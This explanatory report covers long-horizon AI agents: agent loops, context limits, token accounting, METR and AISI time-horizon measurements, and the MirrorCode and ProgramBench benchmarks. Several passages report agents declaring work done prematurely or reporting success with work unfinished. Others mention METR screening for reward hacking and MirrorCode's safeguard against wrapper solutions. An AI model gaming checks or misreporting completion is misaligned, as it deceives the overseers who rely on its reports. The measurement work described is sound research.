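# Long-Horizon Autonomous Work by Frontier AI Models: Coherence, Self-Written Notes and Recovery from Errors

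## What does it mean for a model to work alone on a long task?

In long-horizon autonomous work, an AI model carries a task through many dependent steps, often for hours or days, with nobody directing it along the way. These models are large language models, which read and produce text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. A language model can only produce text, so to repair a program or run an experiment it needs software that carries out its requests and returns the results. Engineers call this software a harness (or scaffold), and they call a model that works through one an agent. A run is one attempt at a task by an agent, from start to stop. Many runs have a token budget, the total number of tokens the agent may process before the harness stops it.

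### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and the loop is about that simple. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The example is a small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

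The harness first assembles a prompt, meaning everything the model will read. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules about which folders the agent may change, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model reads the prompt, writes some reasoning, and then writes a tool call, in this case a command to print the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The prompt now includes the README, so the model can write a tool call that makes an edit, and the same steps repeat.

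The loop stops when the model writes a message that contains no tool call. "I added a diagram" ends the work, whether or not the diagram is any good, because nothing in the basic loop compares the message with the file. Some tasks come with a better signal. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the example is an agent with a failing test suite to fix. It runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports that all three pass. The test suite here is a checker, which means anything outside the model that tells it whether its work is right. (The two companies use the word "turn" differently, which can trip up a reader of both. OpenAI means everything from the request to the final answer, and Anthropic means one round trip to the tools.)

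### Why the history outgrows the window

In this basic loop, the model's only information from earlier calls is what the harness puts in the prompt, so the harness resends the history every time. The history keeps growing, but it is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Input and output both count towards the limit, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls can use up the window.

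*TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Codex or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in their daily work. When the prompt grew from one step to the next, it grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. At that rate, an empty context window of 200,000 tokens fills in roughly 115 steps, and one of a million tokens in roughly 570. The median session had only 15 steps that followed a tool result, and about one session in ten reached the limit and had its history cut back. But the longest 1% of sessions had more than 1,100 such steps.

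A larger context window postpones the problem but doesn't fully solve it, because models also use long contexts less well than short ones. Anthropic says that models' recall becomes gradually less accurate as the window fills, and expects this to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

Harnesses therefore work around the limit. Compaction replaces the older part of a run's history with a summary so that work can continue. Notes are files outside the context window that the model writes during a run and rereads later. A sub-agent is a separate model instance that does part of an agent's work. It starts with a fresh context window, may go through tens of thousands of tokens, and typically returns a summary of one or two thousand tokens.

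Each of these leaves something out of the model's view, and it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one way to address this, which is to store a complete log of events outside the context window so that the agent can retrieve any part of it.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

It is easy to treat all this as one problem about memory. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, argue that researchers routinely run together three separate properties. A long horizon is a property of the task: the number of decisions or actions, one after another, that lead from the start to the finish. A long context is a property of the model: how many tokens it can read at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and it means that information from one step or session is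 still available at a later one. (A single annotator sorted the papers, largely by rule, so the survey's counts deserve some caution. The definitions don't depend on them.)

A long task, a long context and long-term memory can each occur without the other two. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves, so the task is long. But the right next move depends only on where the disks are now, so a model could in principle solve the puzzle with a very short prompt and no record of its earlier moves. Answering a question about one clause in a thousand-page contract requires a long context but is not a long task, because the model reads several hundred thousand tokens and answers once. An assistant that stores its user's preference for metric units and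 applies it in each brief chat has long-term memory but no long task or long context.

The distinction matters when someone offers evidence about one property as evidence about another. Finding a sentence in a huge document is evidence that a model can use long context, but only weak evidence that it can carry out a thousand dependent steps.

Chen and colleagues add a second way to classify systems, by where they keep the history of their work. If everything fits in one window, the typical failure is that the model overlooks text in it. If one attempt spans several windows, the model tends to lose information between them. If a system carries information from one task to the next, the stored material tends to become outdated or interfere with the new task. Runs of many hours mostly fall under the second case, though notes can cause the third kind of problem within a single run too.

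### Coherence, and how agents lose it

An agent is coherent if its actions stay consistent with one goal and with its current plan over the whole run. It can abandon an approach it finds hopeless and still be coherent, as long as its later actions follow the new plan. A coherent agent can also be wrong, since it can follow a bad plan consistently.

Chen and colleagues name three failures that single-step tests don't reveal. Suppose an agent has to move a shop's records to a new database. It might lose the goal. For example, it starts tuning a slow page, then the next one, and four hours later it is speeding up the website instead of moving the records, though each step made sense after the one before. Or it might keep the goal but forget a decision, so that at step 400 it writes code that expects prices in whole euros, although at step 40 it chose to store them in cents. Or it might remember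 everything but stop too soon, reporting success with half of the records still in the old database.

Developers have seen versions of all three. Anthropic warns users that compaction may drop specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the harness includes in every request. Chen and colleagues cite work in which compaction silently erased safety constraints that an agent had received at the start. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* reports that Claude would run out of context halfway through building a feature and have to guess in the next session what had happened. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that earlier ones had made progress, and declare the job done.

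The causes can be stranger than lost information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic changed the harness to restart it with an empty context window. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model the company tried, did not do this, so the resets were unnecessary.

One remedy probably won't fix all of these problems. A note can preserve the decision about cents, and a test suite can catch the missing records if somebody wrote a test for them. Neither helps much with the four hours spent on page speed, because the notes may be accurate and the tests may all pass.

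### From the loops of 2023 to present systems

The loop is several years old. ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* traces a progression from single model calls, to calls that could use a tool, to fixed chains of calls written by a developer, to agents, where the model itself controls the loop. ReAct, a method from 2022, already alternated reasoning, action and observation, and in 2023 hobbyists gave similar loops open-ended goals, most famously in AutoGPT. These agents soon went astray, often by repeating the same few steps. In response, researchers built systems to support the model. Chen and colleagues single out Reflexion, in which an agent wrote feedback on its failed attempts for use in the next one; Voyager, which built up a library of skills in the game Minecraft; and MemGPT, which moved text in and out of the context window much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk.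 Agents still had trouble in early 2025, when the Vending-Bench test had models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens per run. Every model had some runs that went off track and rarely recovered, and these failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up. In Anthropic's harness of late 2025, one agent split a project into a task list and others built it feature by feature. By March 2026, Anthropic had moved to a planner, a generator and an evaluator. A basic version now takes an evening to build with a short script and a data file, according to Osmani's *Long-running Agents*. The models also improved over these years, and Chen and colleagues consider separating their contribution from the harness's to be the most consequential open measurement problem.

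### Counting tokens

Reports of long runs often give their size in tokens, sometimes in billions. The total usually counts input and output for every model call, and most of it is repetition because each call rereads the history. In a run of 500 calls that each reread 100,000 tokens, the agent processes 50 million tokens of input. If it writes 900 tokens per call, it writes 450,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total, and it never has much more than 100,000 tokens in context at once.

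The total also grows faster than the history does. If the first prompt holds $c$ tokens and each step adds $g$, then $N$ steps process

$$Nc + g\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. With $c$ = 20,000 and $g$ = 1,750, the hundredth prompt is about 193,000 tokens long, while the hundred prompts together come to 10.7 million. Two hundred steps come to almost 39 million. Compaction breaks this pattern by cutting the prompt back whenever it nears the limit, and from then on the total rises roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

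The 100,000 reread tokens in the 500-call example are close to practice, but 900 written tokens per call is somewhat high. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median call reread about 119,000 tokens of history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Over all sessions, the agents processed 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 52.56 billion were stored history, and wrote 186.9 million. Rereading is cheap per token because a provider can keep the computation for text it has just processed and charge about a tenth of the normal price when the same text is sent again. This works because the harness adds to the end of the prompt and leaves the beginning unchanged. Even so, rereading made up about 60% of the estimated bill, and writing only 11%.

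For these reasons, a "billion-token run" is somewhat less impressive than it sounds. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used JavaScript toolkit, to the programming language Rust, largely with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), the work took 72 billion tokens of cached rereading, 5.9 billion of other input and 690 million of output, at an estimated cost of $165,000. The model wrote less than 1% of the total. That is still an enormous amount of text, but many agents produced it in parallel, so no single agent had to stay on course through 78 billion tokens. Work was also divided when Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler in early 2026, for about $20,000. The 2 billion input tokens were spread over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about a million each, which an agent can get through in a few dozen calls.

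Using more tokens also doesn't always lead to more progress. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Across the four runs on each problem, ranked by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents went back to view and edit the same files far more often. Models also used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on problems that all of them solved. The difference was about 2 million tokens for Kimi-K2 and under half a million for GPT-5.

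Those models are now at least a generation old, and a professional would finish nearly all the problems within an hour, so the levelling-off may not carry over to runs of several days. Even so, it makes token counts a poor measure of how much an agent can do. To measure that, researchers mostly use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human would need.

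## How long a task can current models finish?

The best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person about 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) made this estimate for METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI models can do, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The 27 hours are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. About half of the attempts at tasks of this length fail, so a model can't be relied on to finish one.

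### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. (If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.)

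A task has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Next, METR runs an agent six times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each result as a success or a failure. METR's staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking (passing the scoring without doing the work) and check that the agent had enough tokens.

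The last step is to fit a curve. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR assumes that the decline follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success. The number $\alpha$ reflects the model's general level, and $\beta$ is the slope: how much the log of the odds drops each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so $\log_2 t_{50} = \alpha/\beta$. At the 80% horizon the odds are 4, so $\ln 4 = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t_{80}$. Combining the two gives the slope from the two published horizons:

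$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2 (t_{50}/t_{80})}$$

For example, METR first put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from the same METR report. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long, a difference of 2.45 doublings, which makes $\beta$ about 0.565. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-0.565}$, or about 0.57. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

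The slope matters to anyone who needs reliability. If the newest models had the same slope as GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about five hours. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but the curve probably isn't trustworthy that far out. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

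A 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ widely in how often the model succeeds. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same outcome in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's fitted curve would predict if runs were independent. Rerunning a failed agent therefore helps less than one would expect from the overall success rate.

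The logistic curve is mostly a convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and one in which success decays exponentially with human time to a set of mathematical problems. The two curves gave very similar rankings of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. With the new collection, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161.

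Part of the reason is that the estimates for old models went down and those for recent ones went up. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, only because METR had changed the tasks and the evaluation software.

The new collection soon became too easy to measure the strongest models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the collection's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours at least some of the time. That left few failures from which to estimate its limit. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

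METR's update of 20 November therefore uses harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some that would take people far longer than the original tasks and others that are more open-ended, where models still lag behind. The 27-hour figure is for the new tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues also find that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

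The start and end points alone suggest a slightly slower rate than one doubling every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over the 20 months from March 2025. The difference may not mean much, because the two endpoints come from different tasks and METR fits its trend to many models, but it is a reason to treat 3.6 months as approximate.

Forecasters have also had trouble estimating time horizons. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March that looked much too low, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the first guess, but it comes from harder tasks. Both guesses concerned tasks like those in the older collection, on which the horizon might be longer.

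Measuring longer horizons is also getting expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Timing just two people on each task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

### How much difference does the token budget make?

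A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. If the harness stops an agent that was about to succeed, the run counts as a failure, and this happens most on long tasks because they need the most tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Their main experiment tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task in the same simple harness, with compaction. The model learned whether each answer it submitted was correct in only five of the ten attempts. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself.

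McFadyen and colleagues compared the success rate at each benchmark's usual budget with the rate at a much larger one. Where published budgets for a benchmark varied, they measured the gain from the largest of them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
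| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (real software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the spread is nearly as large as the gain. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small, but AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 account of the same research programme, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The two results are compatible because extra tokens help a lot with software up to a budget of several million, which the more generous published evaluations already allow.

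On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and allowing about 600 times as many barely improved their scores. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and still gained 8.3 points without feedback. Part of that gain may come from the scoring. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so a model that kept changing its answer had several chances to be right. When they instead scored the runs without feedback by the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

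Larger token budgets help most clearly in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues reused results from 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI reports that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only in runs with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

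AISI also calculated 80% time horizons from the cyber tasks. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget alone made the measured horizon about seven times longer for the same models on the same tasks. For another recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Applying this increase to the earlier estimate would give a doubling about every 2.9 months, but this is only a rough conversion because the earlier estimate covers a longer period.

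The trend gets steeper because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that later generations could solve more tasks on every benchmark they analysed, and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. Their token use fell less consistently. Despite the average gains, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection, according to AISI.

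### What does a tenfold longer task cost?

AISI's two cyber horizons allow a rough estimate of how the horizon grows with the budget. Suppose that the horizon $H$ follows a power law in the token budget $B$, so that $H$ is proportional to $B^k$. Then

$$k = \frac{\ln(14/2)}{\ln(50/2.5)} = \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20} \approx 0.65$$

With this exponent, a tenfold longer horizon requires about 35 times as many tokens ($10^{1/0.65}$). The budget per hour of human work rises from 1.25 million tokens at a two-hour horizon to about 3.6 million at 14 hours. If the same relationship held, a 140-hour horizon would require about 1.7 billion tokens. One model has used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs.

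The 35 is approximate because it is calculated from two rounded numbers. For the model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.60 and a factor of nearly 50.

AISI also fitted a power law to individual tasks, comparing the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time the task takes a human. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 cyber challenges, and the fitted exponent was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. How close this is to 0.65 depends on which quantity the exponent applies to.

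AISI writes that the tokens needed scale with human time, and the natural reading is that tokens are proportional to human time raised to the power 0.7–1.0. On that reading, a task ten times as long would need 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The exponent of 0.65 above instead gives time as a function of tokens. The equivalent exponent for tokens as a function of time is about 1.5, well outside AISI's range.

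AISI's own examples don't fit the natural reading, which is that token use grows in proportion to the time a human would need (an exponent of 1.0). AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so proportional growth would raise token use from thousands to perhaps ten million. Growth from a thousand to a billion would require an exponent of about 1.8.

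The examples fit better if AISI's exponent applies to tokens, so that human time is proportional to tokens raised to the power 0.7–1.0. A tenfold longer task then needs 10 to 27 times as many tokens, which is not far from 35. This is still somewhat short of billions of tokens for a week's work, so the examples may be only rough. Which way the exponent applies remains uncertain, and this matters a lot in practice because it determines whether longer tasks need fewer or more tokens per hour of human work.

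The two estimates also needn't agree exactly. The successful run that used the fewest tokens shows what a task takes when everything goes well, but an 80% horizon requires the agent to succeed on most attempts, including those where it first tries something that doesn't work.

Rereading the history uses part of the budget, which might explain an exponent between 0.5 and 1. Doubling the budget allows only about 1.4 times as many steps without compaction, and about twice as many with it. If the number of steps is roughly proportional to human time, we would expect the exponent to reflect a mixture of the two. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the exponent also depends on how well a model uses the extra steps.

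### How well do the estimates hold up?

Critics have questioned METR's curve, its human times and its choice of tasks. The formula for the curve assumes that every doubling of human time, $t$, makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption by replacing $\log_2 t$ with a flexible curve that never decreases and is the same for all models. They fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models.

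The new curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for a model. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks left out of the fitting, the curve also predicted results better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

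This matters less for current models, because the estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are now old. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them into human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

More importantly, they note that the relationship between human time and difficulty was roughly straight above 30 minutes but may not stay that way for tasks of several days. If it flattened again, a small improvement in a model could greatly increase its horizon, and if it became steeper, real progress could barely change the horizon.

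The human times are less reliable than the curve. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. It had measured times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January collection. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

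An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At METR's current doubling time, that error equals only a bit more than four months of progress.

Some of the known biases have opposite effects. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler finds that counting the failures would raise horizons by 28–47%. On the other hand, METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert who works on the project every day would need, because the people it hires know much less about the task. It compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time, but the public data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

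Time horizons measured on the WeirdML benchmark grow at a similar rate to METR's, but their values are very different. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that they double every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. It estimates a horizon of 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for the original GPT-4, compared with under four minutes in METR's January estimates. Opus 4.6 therefore has no single time horizon, and a reported horizon means little without knowing which tasks were used to measure it.

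None of these tasks look much like a normal job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to quantify the difference using data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, Naam's METR-based estimates of the time horizon are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

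Those ratios are uncertain, because Naam didn't have METR measurements for the models and inferred them from another index of AI capability. Even a much smaller ratio would still be a serious gap. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Four months is a short period, but this argument casts doubt on the growth rate itself, which the statistical criticisms leave mostly intact. The evidence for rapid exponential growth is strong for self-contained software tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker for work in general.

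It is also unclear what a horizon of several weeks would mean. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on everything before it. A month of software development is much easier to divide, and teams often benefit from dividing it. If large projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep working on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

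Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months. But how long a task agents can finish seems to depend heavily on how precisely the result is specified. For extremely well-specified software, such as a C compiler, Cotra thought in March that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours.

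## Can models build whole programs on their own?

Models often can when the program is modest in size and the agent can check its work against an exact specification. Without those conditions, they usually fail. Four benchmarks from 2026 let agents run long enough to attempt whole projects, and the best scores at publication ranged from 0% to 56% of projects completed.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

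In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, developed the benchmark with METR and released it in June 2026. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. All run from the command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text in reply.

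The agent gets a copy of the program that it can run but not open, along with documentation and example tests. It can try any input on the original and see the output, and it can score its own code against the visible tests any number of times. It has no internet access. The harness is simple, with a command line, a text editor, the scoring tool and compaction.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass one, the new program must print exactly the same output and error messages as the original. An attempt counts as a solution only if it passes every test. On average 34% of the tests are hidden, so an agent that only stored the answers to the visible ones would fail. Before scoring, Epoch AI moves the agent's code to an environment without the original program, because otherwise the agent could write a thin wrapper that calls the original.

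Epoch AI highlights the example of gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, far above METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours for the best current models. A model with that horizon and GPT-5's slope would finish 29% of 80-hour tasks and 7% of 680-hour tasks. One success is consistent with those odds, but it also fits Cotra's view that agents can finish much longer tasks when the result is precisely specified.

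The new gotree, however, failed under MirrorCode's rule, which requires a program to pass every test. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, which seems fair because the rule is very strict. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests would pass all of them only 13.5% of the time.

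### How much of MirrorCode can agents solve?

Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Even when they failed, models typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar.

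Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's results for each program. Seventeen of the 25 programs were solved in at least one run, and for four more the best run passed over 99% of the tests. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Ten of the 25 programs are in the smallest size group, so at least seven of the 17 solved programs are medium or large.

It is less clear whether models solved any of the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved a program in the largest group, but the paper says that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both can be true if the paper counts near-perfect versions as successes, as it does with gotree, or if pkl belongs to the medium group.

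Line counts aren't a good guide to difficulty here. One of the targets, qsv_select, comes from a project of 87,000 lines, but it only selects and reorders the columns of a table.

Epoch AI now maintains a leaderboard with different rules from the paper's, so the 56% isn't comparable with the scores there.

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
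| Languages the agent must write in | All six for small and medium programs | Two per program, usually Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The same model would probably score lower on the leaderboard, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs that agents solve reliably. The time limit also excludes runs like the longest one Epoch AI describes, in which an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. If The Decoder is right about the largest programs, the agent's program still failed at least one test.

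### Did the models already know the programs?

All the target programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did.

This makes it unlikely that the models were mostly reciting code, but memorisation may still have helped, and Epoch AI doesn't rule that out. The comparison can't show how much it helped, because the programs that models remember may also be harder for unrelated reasons. Writing in another language probably makes memorisation less useful, because an agent working in Ada can't copy Go code line by line, although it might remember how the original program was organised.

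A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that the targets are mostly collections of small standard functions, with plenty of examples in the training data and little overall architecture. If so, a model can finish a large program by doing many small tasks one after another. A toolkit with 40 separate commands fits this description fairly well, but an interpreter or a configuration language probably doesn't.

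Clark draws the more favourable conclusion that an agent can learn how an unfamiliar program works purely from its inputs and outputs. MirrorCode isn't a very clean test of this, because the agent also has about two thirds of the tests to guide it.

### Why did ProgramBench give much lower scores?

ProgramBench, also from 2026, gives the agent less help than MirrorCode. Its 200 target programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. In both benchmarks, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation but has no source code or internet access. ProgramBench hides all the tests it uses for scoring.

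No model in the original *ProgramGym* evaluation (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) fully solved any program. The best model passed an average of 55.1% of each program's tests. Opus 4.7 averaged 50.9% and passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs. The strict rule for a full solution can't explain these results, because MirrorCode uses the same rule and even failed attempts there usually pass 90% of the tests.

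The harness explains part of it. The original evaluation used a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues used Claude Code as their baseline because runs often exceed a 256,000-token context window and Claude Code can compact the history. They then built a more elaborate harness, Program-Agent, on top of Claude Code.

In Program-Agent, one session studies the original program and writes down how it behaves. Another session writes the new program from those notes, without access to the original. A review session then runs both programs and lists the differences for the next round of coding. The process runs for up to five rounds. If the code stops compiling and a retry doesn't fix it, the harness restores the last version that worked.

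This raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, from 34.9% of tests to 55.7%. A version that Yang and colleagues had trained on similar tasks went from 42.8% to 56.3%. With only one round, the trained version scored 43.5%, barely more than with Claude Code alone, and with three rounds it scored 54.1%. So nearly all of the gain came from going back to compare the new program with the original, rather than from dividing the work between sessions.

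But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already scored 57.7% with Claude Code, gained only 1.3 points. A better harness can help a weaker model a lot, but none of these setups finished more than one program in 200.

The missing tests are probably a bigger reason for the gap with MirrorCode. A manual page for a small tool is nearly a specification, but a usage guide for FFmpeg leaves out most of what someone would need to rebuild it. The agent has to discover the remaining features by experiment, and it gets no signal if it overlooks one. In MirrorCode, the visible tests at least show which features matter.

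The programs also differ, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Running MirrorCode with all of its tests hidden would give a direct comparison, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Projects without an original to copy

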